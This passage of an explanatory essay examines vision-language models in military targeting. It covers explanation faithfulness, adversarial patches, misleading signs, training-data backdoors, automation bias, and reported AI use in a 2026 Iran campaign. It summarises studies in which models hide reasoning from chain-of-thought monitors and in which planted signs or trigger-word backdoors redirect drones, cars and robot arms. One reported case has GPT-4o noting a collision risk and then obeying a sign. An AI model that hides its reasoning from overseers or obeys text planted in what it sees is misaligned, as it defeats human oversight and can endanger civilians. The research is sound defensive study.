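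Across eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of pictures, mentions of the erased object correlated only weakly with the size of the shift. When the models reasoned before answering, the average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, where zero would mean no relationship. The averages were higher for explanations written after the answer, at 0.30 and 0.26. This is surprising, because reasoning that comes first can affect the answer.

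Part of that gap may be noise. In a check on one model, passing a picture through the editing software without erasing anything produced a shift more than half as large as erasing an object did when the model reasoned first, and just over a third as large when it answered first. Such noise would lower the correlation, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger than the measured correlation.

A supplier could make explanations look good by using a cruder score from the same experiment. This score counts a failure only when erasing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. The models averaged between 90 and 95 per cent, but erasing an object rarely changes the top answer. If it changed the answer as often as in the check on one model, explanations that never mentioned the object would still have scored about 86 to 91 per cent.

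### Reasoning that models do not write down

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that as models improve, their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to why they reached their answers. Both studies concern the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, but neither is about images or targeting.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong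 competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

People can usually tell within a second or two whether a man is raising his hands. If a model can do mathematics in its head that would take a person 40 minutes, it probably doesn't need to write anything to make that judgment, and the explanation it gives may play no part in it. The model may still need to write out its reasoning to produce a long plan that coordinates several drones.

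OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Training with rewards and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures "imperfect proxies" but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

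An army therefore shouldn't expect the next generation of models to fix the problem by itself, because better prediction makes a model more useful but its written reasoning less necessary. Some evidence points the other way. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable" and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing.

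Developers may also be able to train models to reason more openly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its eventual output made harmful answers easier to predict. This helps catch bad behaviour, but a commander also needs to know what in the image led to the answer. The sentence "this man looks dangerous" strongly predicts the answer "hostile" without identifying what in the picture made him look dangerous.

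### Testing parts of an explanation

Explanations can still be useful, because people can check some parts of them without trusting the model. Suppose a VLM's output includes the claims that a man is holding a rifle, his truck's engine is running and he is waiting for the convoy.

The rifle is the easiest part to check. The army can require the model to draw a box around it, and an analyst or a separate detector can then check whether the box contains a rifle. To test whether the rifle affected the answer, a technician can erase it from the image and run the model again, as Menzat and colleagues did with everyday objects. This second test is important because a model can draw a box that has no bearing on its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied models that include pieces of visual evidence in their reasoning, and found that their answers changed a lot when the text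 was altered but hardly at all when the visual evidence was.

A thermal camera could show whether the truck's engine is warm. This check is most useful when the second sensor fails for different reasons from the first, so another VLM analyzing the same video would be a poor substitute. The closest published evidence comes from medicine, where Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart scans that compares its models' answers across different types of data. It also checks those answers against the ones the models give when the question is reworded or the image is missing. The system reduced descriptions of nonexistent images to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy, even though the individual models still produced them.

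A targeting system could easily run its model with and without the image and compare the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this comparison because the output alone doesn't show whether a model used the image. If the model calls the man hostile both with and without the video, the answer came from the prompt. Contradictions in the written reasoning are another warning sign. Balasubramanian and colleagues found models that reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, but this happened less often with visual cues, where a warning would be most useful.

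Interpretability tools examine the network itself. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified components that contribute to hallucinated objects in five models. Suppressing these components cut such hallucinations by up to 76 per cent and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. This is stronger evidence about causes than anything a model writes about itself, but an army renting a commercial model may not have the access to its internals that these tools require.

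These tools can also mislead. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that the commonly assumed link between inventing an object and paying less attention to the image largely disappeared when first mentions of an object were separated from later ones. The link had appeared because invented objects are more often first mentions.

No box or thermal reading can confirm the claim that the man is waiting for the convoy. Erasing the rifle from the image would show only whether the model's guess depended on it. The testable parts of an explanation are mostly about perception, and claims about intent still need outside evidence.

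### The comparison with human explanations

People also reconstruct their reasons afterwards. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. The VLMs that favoured an object on one side without mentioning its position behaved similarly. An analyst in Kabul might have cited the heavy containers as grounds for suspicion, even though the earlier report about a Corolla had probably shaped how the analyst saw them.

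Perfect faithfulness is too strict a standard for a VLM's explanations, since no human witness would meet it and armies still accept explanations from analysts. But armies have reason to demand more of a VLM than of an analyst. Colleagues can hold an analyst to an explanation in later cases, and a superior can discipline an analyst who gives a false one. A VLM faces no such consequences, and a follow-up question may simply produce another plausible paragraph. Its hidden biases also spread further, because an army may run the same model in every unit, whereas analysts' biases differ and sometimes cancel out.

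The people in the study by Alzahrani and colleagues also interpreted unusual pictures far more accurately than the models did. The study tested accuracy, not explanations, but a reason made up afterwards does less harm if the person saw the scene correctly.

A model is easier to examine than an analyst in one respect. A technician can remove the scarf from the image, clear the model's memory and run it a thousand times, but nobody can do this with an analyst who has already seen the man on the roof. An army that could run this test but relies on the model's own explanation instead has less excuse than one that trusts an analyst's explanation.

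## Can an opponent mislead the model through what it sees?

Armies deceived enemy observers long before software could analyze images. Soldiers hide vehicles under nets, paint false markings and set out dummies to draw fire. In 1944 an American unit in Europe used inflatable tanks, recorded engine noise and fake radio traffic to imitate much larger forces. These tricks had to look or sound right to a person.

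An opponent can mislead a vision-language model with tricks that wouldn't fool a person. A pattern that means nothing to people can change the model's output, and so can words in view. An opponent who knows which model an army uses can test tricks on a copy of it, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

The opponent can also try to distort how the model describes an object it has labelled correctly. A VLM might identify a tank but describe it as abandoned, or place it beside a field hospital, and either description could change whether a commander may strike it. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws a similar contrast for self-driving cars, where earlier physical attacks tried to change the category or location a model reported, whereas a driving VLM writes a whole instruction in free text. *Devil in the Lens*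 (2026) tests 12 VLMs on six kinds of manipulation, including the framing of news events.

### Changed appearance

An image model learns whatever visual features help it predict the labels or captions in its training data. People barely notice some of these features, so a pattern printed on a vehicle can add or hide them while people still see a vehicle with an odd paint job.

The best evidence from physical tests filmed from the air concerns object detectors, which matter for VLMs because in systems like the one Barkley and colleagues built, a detector chooses which frame the VLM gets. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on and around real cars, then filmed a street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. On the street, patterns on the roof cut the detector's average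 confidence that a vehicle was there to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. Patterns laid around the car had worked best in simulation but did worse outdoors, leaving confidence at 43 and 75 per cent of normal. The car-park results were erratic, with one roof pattern leaving confidence at 21 per cent of normal in shade and another leaving it at 75 per cent in sun.

Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an old model called YOLOv3. Part of the drop in accuracy also came from covering the roof at all, whatever the pattern. In their digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and the optimised pattern lowered it to 6.

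Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got much weaker results. In simulation, their best-studied pattern succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres, where its detail blurs together. They then printed the pattern, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them at distances that imitated this range of altitudes. The attack failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If the true success rate were 13 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row, so the test rules out rates above roughly 13 per cent but not the 12 per cent that the simulation predicted. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven poses, and treating each pose as a single trial would raise the limit to about 35 per cent.

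Attackers seem to do better at closer range. Shrestha and colleagues took two usable photographs from nearer than their simulated range, and one of them fooled the detector. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle, tested against three groups of vision models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a printed patch made a real robot fail every task in a handful of trials, although the attackers had no access to its vision-language-action model. An opponent probably can't rely on a roof sticker to hide a truck from a drone at 60 metres, but a small attack drone closing in on its target is more vulnerable to such attacks.

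### Small changes to pixels

An opponent who can alter the image file itself can make changes too small for people to notice. The usual explanation is that a network adds up a very large number of inputs. In a simplified model with one weighted sum, the most that such changes can shift the result is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on pixel value $i$, $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, random noise of that strength would typically shift the sum by about 0.2, because most of the changes cancel out. If all the changes pushed the sum in the same direction, they would shift it by about 75. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes add up inside them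 in the same way.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested four small open VLMs using only knowledge of their image encoders. In one example, a model described an altered picture of a tank as an ambulance, though the picture looked unchanged. Addad and Kapusta work at the defence company Thales.

Making a description wrong was far easier than controlling what replaced it. At least 93 per cent of the altered images got a description that no longer matched the original. Attempts to make the model describe a particular other image worked between 2 and 47 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Zini and colleagues paired the images at random, so an attack might have had to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Making it describe a tank as a truck might be easier, but they didn't measure that.

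None of these images passed through a camera. In the field, the opponent would have to get into the data link or the software that handles the video. Someone with that access could also replace the footage, but an analyst would be more likely to notice.

### Words and symbols in the scene

Misleading the model with written words is more practical. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so contrastive training teaches a model to associate an object with whatever text is on it. The language model also has no reliable way to distinguish the army's orders from orders written on a signboard. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that in the largest set of real-world tests, which covered 99 VLMs, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

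In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs against drones and cars controlled by two VLMs, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. The first three rows below come from images they had not used to design the signs. The last two come from a small robotic car's camera, with printed signs and an obstacle ahead. The figures show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
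|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a particular police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving in traffic | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without signs matter because InternVL made many of these mistakes even when there was no sign. In a simulated flight, a drone that had always chosen the clear roof landed on the debris-covered one in 92 per cent of runs once a sign labelled that roof safe.

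GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL on every row, and Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads better. If they're right, models could become easier to mislead as they get better at reading, unless developers also train them to treat signs as unreliable. Both models are old now, and tests by Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed that newer ones vary a good deal.

Many ordinary signs failed, and finding wording that worked took a systematic search. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method for attackers who can't query the target system and don't know what its user has asked, so an opponent could search without using the army's own equipment.

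The most worrying part of the *CHAI* results is GPT-4o's reasoning. In one case the model wrote that driving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to proceed because a sign suggested it was safe. An officer who received only the final instruction would have no reason to check the image. One who did look at it would probably spot the sign, though signs in Chinese and Spanish also misled the model.

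### Corrupted training data

An opponent can also tamper with the training data before the army uses the model. If a rare cue in the data always comes with the same response, the model easily learns the link. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Ordinary tests won't reveal it because they don't contain the cue.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a robot arm to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 normal demonstrations and three corrupted ones containing a trigger word. Without that word in its instructions, the arm succeeded about half the time, as did an arm trained only on normal data. With the word, it failed all 90 attempts and froze in one position. A single corrupted demonstration cut success with the trigger word to 7 per cent. The right baseline for that result is 28 per cent, the uncorrupted model's score with the same word, because the odd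 word alone lowered its performance.

That trigger was typed, so an enemy could not set it off by showing something to a camera. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) uses an object in view as the trigger instead. Corrupting 1 per cent of the demonstrations was enough for the object to redirect the robot's whole movement, including in trials on a real robot.

Training a model on more data may not protect it from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Around 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models across that range. All of these models are small by current standards, and none handled images.

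### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armies inherit such weaknesses when they adapt commercial foundation models, which are large, trained on broad data, and adapted or prompted for many tasks. Opponents can plant material on the public web and wait for developers to collect it. They could also work through the many people who label data or rate a model's answers. Military and safety-critical engineering normally requires traceability, a record of where every component came from, which nobody can provide for a model trained on scraped web pages. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armies may have to keep their models separate from commercial ones. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, goes further and sees a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until there is better evidence of safety.

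The poisoning experiments above came out later and support the argument about training data. The premise that armies depend on civilian technology also looks sound. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that many deployed military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. But they propose a different remedy. They want regulation to be based on how a system behaves, and civilian AI researchers to help write it.

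*Mind the Gap* is less convincing where it suggests that someone can always construct an attack that works across all existing foundation models. Zini and colleagues tested a method that succeeded up to 47 per cent of the time on one model but about 2 per cent on another. Separation would reduce exposure to poisoned web pages and deprive opponents of a public copy to practise on, but a military model that can read would still read misleading signs. A model trained on a small, fully vetted dataset would also probably lose much of the general knowledge that makes a VLM useful. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a separate model would still make mistakes and that opponents could still extract information from its outputs.

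### Do the defences hold?

A pattern designed for an ordinary camera may not show up in infrared, so using several sensors is an obvious defence, but it can fail. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, tested this defence digitally by altering the colours inside familiar logos and pasting them into pairs of visible and infrared images. On four datasets, between 29 and 90 per cent of the logos made both the visible-light and infrared models give the same wrong answer, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The second sensor hardly helped on street scenes with crowds, because the attack fooled the visible-light model 91 per cent of the time and both models 90 per cent of the time.

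Those figures overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The researchers designed a new logo for each pair of images, had access to the models' full scores, and used software to predict how each logo would look in infrared, without printing any. Sensors that measure different physical properties should be harder to fool at the same time. A laser scanner measures shape, for example, so changing a vehicle's colours should affect its readings much less. An inflatable tank of the right shape might fool the scanner but not a thermal sensor, unless the tank contained a heater.

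Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated images labeled with the correct answers. It tends to help most against manipulations like those in the training set, so an opponent will try to use different ones. Zini and colleagues also cite research suggesting that it can make the model somewhat less accurate on normal images.

Checks on the input can be simpler. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three defences against 20 misleading texts on a sorting robot: a warning in the prompt, a second verification step and software that masks text in the image. These substantially reduced the risk, but each involved trade-offs. Masking, for instance, would also remove a genuine minefield warning. Because the list of texts was fixed, the test can't show what would happen if an attacker learned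 about the defence and wrote a new text. Backdoors are even harder to counter. Bühler and Schutera note that general-purpose defences, such as cleaning up the prompt, have proved inadequate against them in vision-language-action models.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on this problem. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need "progressively less knowledge" of their target and are increasingly effective against defences. The GARD programme was due to wind down in 2024 after passing some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

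Its successor in practice, SABER, has a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attack ground vehicles and then drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will have to consider several sensors at once, including lidar (laser scanning) on the ground vehicles and thermal cameras on the drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected sensors and data links. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year SABER contract in May, so the work may well continue into 2028.

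According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI are "largely unknown". That seems a fair assessment of both the attacks and the defences. None of these studies shows a defence holding against an opponent who knows about it and keeps trying. But an opponent in a war may not know which model is in use, can't control the light or the distance, and often won't learn whether a trick worked. An army can make attacks harder by keeping its models secret and changing them often.

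### Can context expose a deception?

A detector that recognises the outline of a tank will also classify a good inflatable one as a tank. A VLM could in principle detect that the tank has left no tracks, that a corner is sagging, or that it hasn't moved in a week while everything around it has. Two of the VLMs that Barkley and colleagues tested rejected every false tank, but the false tanks were ordinary vehicles not designed to deceive. There seems to be no public test of VLMs against real military decoys.

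The closest evidence comes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), which describes a defence that checks the text on signs against the rest of the scene. In a drone-landing example, the system compared a misleading message with the people visible on the roof, rejected the message and chose a safer roof. It also ignored an advertisement that had made an unprotected driving model turn right. The same unprotected model drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign, which shows why telling a model to ignore all text would be a poor solution.

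Context helps only if the system gives it enough weight, which GPT-4o failed to do with the obstacle in front of the car. Opponents can also fake context. If they expect a VLM to look for tracks, they can make tracks, as armies already do to fool human analysts. But faking a whole scene takes more work than faking an outline, and gives opponents more chances to make a mistake.

### Ruses and perfidy

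Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits deception through ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law protects someone, intending to betray that confidence. The standard example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who accept.

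| Act | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Setting out an inflatable tank | A permitted ruse |
| Using a pattern that makes a detector miss a real tank | A permitted ruse, much like ordinary camouflage |
| Pretending to be wounded in order to shoot an approaching patrol | Perfidy |
| Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck | Unlawful misuse of the emblem, even if nobody dies as a result |
| Using a pattern that people ignore but a VLM reads as "ambulance" | Unsettled |

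The last case is difficult because no person has seen a protected sign. It could count as camouflage that works on software. But a commander who relies on the VLM would believe that the vehicle is an ambulance, and fighters who used that belief to get close and kill would do much the same damage to trust in protected status as a false emblem would. The ban on perfidy would not apply if the vehicle merely escaped attack, because nobody would have been killed, injured or captured. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* notes that few writers have examined how such techniques interact with the rules on perfidy and precautions.

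Responsibility is also unclear when deceiving the model sends a weapon towards civilians. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) finds it ambiguous whether the system's user or the opponent who interfered with it should bear the attacker's legal duties. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* compares this with electronic warfare in Ukraine, where jamming makes incoming missiles miss their targets. Whoever is responsible, an army that knows its model is easy to mislead has an extra reason to check the model's output before firing.

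Fake surrenders also endanger people who really are surrendering. An army that has lost soldiers to a fake surrender may be tempted to discount the next one. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A soldier who has truly surrendered does not lose protection because others faked theirs. But an army that uses a machine to recognize surrenders could make it discount all of them by changing one setting.

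Raising the threshold might not stop the fakes. Suppose a system holds fire whenever a VLM gives a person a surrender score above 0.7. A frightened man waving a shirt from behind a wall scores 0.75, and a fighter wearing a pattern designed to fool the model scores 0.98. If the army responds to the trick by raising the threshold to 0.9, the rule still protects the fighter but no longer protects the frightened man.

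## Do people still judge for themselves once the machine has interpreted the scene?

When a VLM misreads a scene or is deceived, the usual safeguard is a person who checks its output before anyone fires. This works only if the person sometimes disagrees with the model. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, an officer accepts the description "armed man on the roof" although the video shows a man with a broom. In an error of omission, the model leaves out the child in the doorway and the officer never looks for one.

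VLMs may make errors of omission more likely than object detectors do, because a written description can seem complete and a busy officer may not open the image.

### What individuals do in experiments

The most relevant experiment, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether labels on a screen change people's decisions to shoot. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, only four of whom had combat experience.

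Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In half the clips a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other half a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadet aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and no one else.

The researchers put a correct text label on a third of the clips, an incorrect one on another third, and none on the rest. They wrote the labels themselves to imitate commercial software. The labels had no effect on the first 54 cadets, who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27. The table shows how often the cadets decided correctly.

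| Label on the clip | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper presents these as results for the cabin clips alone, but they match its averages for all the clips.)

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With blurred footage, the cadets did best when the labels were wrong. This is almost certainly chance, because the gap between 72.2 and 66.7 per cent is about six decisions out of 108. With so few decisions, a real effect of ten percentage points could also have gone unnoticed.

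This is weak evidence against automation bias, mainly because half the labels that appeared were wrong. An aid like that is useless, and many of the cadets said they stopped trusting it after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels about 80 per cent reliable in future experiments. People are more likely to become complacent about a system that has been right for weeks, and this experiment couldn't test that. The cadets also had one person to watch, plenty of time and no other work.

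The cadets' own mistakes are more worrying. According to the paper's statistical model, a cadet who watched clear footage of someone in military clothing, with an incorrect label, had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle but only 32 per cent if the person held a camera. Cadets therefore shot the person with the camera about two times in three, and about four times in five when the footage was blurred. The camera's unusual shape probably explains much of this.

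The paper instead concludes that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. It reports that with clear footage they were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. These figures contradict the paper's own model, but they make sense if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were. On that reading, the cadets were too quick to fire, and about three in ten shots were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

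Most of the cadets also felt they had made the right decision even when they hadn't, and the cadets were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear. So they did judge for themselves, but often badly. Keeping human judgment independent of the machine protects civilians only if the human is good at the task.

The cadets' comments on the labels also don't match their decisions very well. In the blurred round, cadets reported a negative effect on the decision in 45.2 per cent of answers about incorrect labels, yet their accuracy didn't fall. Perhaps the labels distracted the cadets without changing their minds. Either way, asking officers whether the software influences them is a poor test of whether it does.

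*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

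The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one difference seems important for targeting. The cadets could watch the person while they decided, whereas the participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues had only their memory of a brief image. An officer who gets a VLM's description together with the video is in a position more like the cadets', while one who gets only the description has even less to go on than the participants who had briefly seen the image.

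Explanations can reduce or increase over-reliance on AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch.

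Neither study was about targeting, but together they suggest that a box around a supposed rifle would help an officer more than a claim about intent. Such a claim may persuade the officer without making a mistake easier to find.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

An experiment shows how a person responds to what is on a screen. In a war, an institution decides what appears on that screen, how many cases arrive in an hour, and what happens to an officer who keeps rejecting them. Reports from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, give some information about these decisions but very little about what any reviewer thought.

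The main software was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the highest-priority targets and help choose weapons. The technology news site The Decoder, drawing on reports in the Guardian and The Washington Post, says the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The site says it also recommended weapons based on stockpiles and past results, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

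If that last detail is right, the software was producing output on the question that division-of-labour proposals reserve for people. People could still have been judging for themselves. A military lawyer could use a machine's legal assessment as a list of points to check, or could accept it unchecked, and a record that said only "approved" wouldn't show which had happened.

Anthropic's Claude was one part of this system. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude over a dispute with Anthropic. Defense One (2026) disputes accounts that put Claude at the centre of operations and stresses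 that it is part of the larger Maven system.

Shoker and Dorsey also write in *Testing the Limits* that the military used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that it had used machine vision in the targeting cycle since 2021. It is unclear whether Claude examined imagery itself or worked on text that other components had produced. The campaign is therefore good evidence that language models are used in targeting, but weaker evidence about VLMs in particular.

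### How much time did reviewers have?

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

Shoker and Dorsey also give a figure of roughly 1,000 a day, but for targets that AI systems generated. The total of 13,000 averages about 340 strikes a day, so the rate of 1,000 strikes a day describes only the opening of the war. If the software kept generating 1,000 targets a day, the military didn't strike most of them. That could be because reviewers rejected many, or just because aircraft and missiles were limited.

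The time American reviewers spent on each target does not seem to be public, and it can't be calculated from the totals alone. A single team working for 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, while 50 teams sharing the work would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets months or years in advance. They would then have had more time to check each one, but the information could also have gone out of date.

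The often-quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from Gaza. Shoker and Dorsey mention reports that some Israeli soldiers had only that long to validate a target from a list of 37,000. This was a different army in a different war, so the figure can't replace the missing American one. Still, 20 seconds is also about the length of the clips the Australian cadets watched. That may be long enough to see whether a man is carrying a rifle, but not to find out whether the building he is entering has become a school.

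In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The numbers above don't prove the witnesses right, but they show why we learn little from being told only that a human approved each strike.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the campaign, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren, according to a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews (*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) puts the toll at 175 or more.

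The school stood on the edge of a site belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Human Rights Watch later said, citing The New York Times, that the building had once been part of the naval base American forces were attacking. That earlier use is probably central to what went wrong.

Turse reports that a preliminary American military inquiry blamed a "targeting error". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike, and concluded that it was a war crime. According to the mission, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but didn't verify it sufficiently. The mission found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes. It judged that failing to update the intelligence was worse than negligence, because the attackers knew there was a substantial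 risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

The American account is still incomplete. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. The UN mission asked to meet American officials and got no response, so it reached its conclusions without their records.

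In July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). The elections have passed, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the report.

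No published official finding establishes that AI contributed to the strike, and none rules it out. The failure that the UN mission describes doesn't require any AI. A human analyst working from an old file could have listed the building as part of the base, and another could have approved the strike without checking. But AI could have contributed in several ways:

- A model might have examined imagery of the site and mistaken the school for a military building.
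- Software might have taken an outdated entry from a database and ranked it highly, without anyone or anything checking its age.
- Software might have had nothing to do with this target but produced so many others that reviewers had less time for it.

A better VLM might prevent the first of these possibilities, a rule about the age of data might prevent the second, and a limit on targets per reviewer might prevent the third. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know who or what nominated the building, which data supported the nomination, and how long each person spent on it. In a later test by Vals AI, several models marked this same school as a target, which shows that a model can make such a mistake but not that one did so in February.

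After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI could be sensible, because a program can compare hundreds of targets with a current list of schools and a recent satellite image without fatigue. But the check would be useless if the program used the same old file as the original nomination. The two would then agree, and a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation.

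### Earlier strikes in Iraq and Somalia

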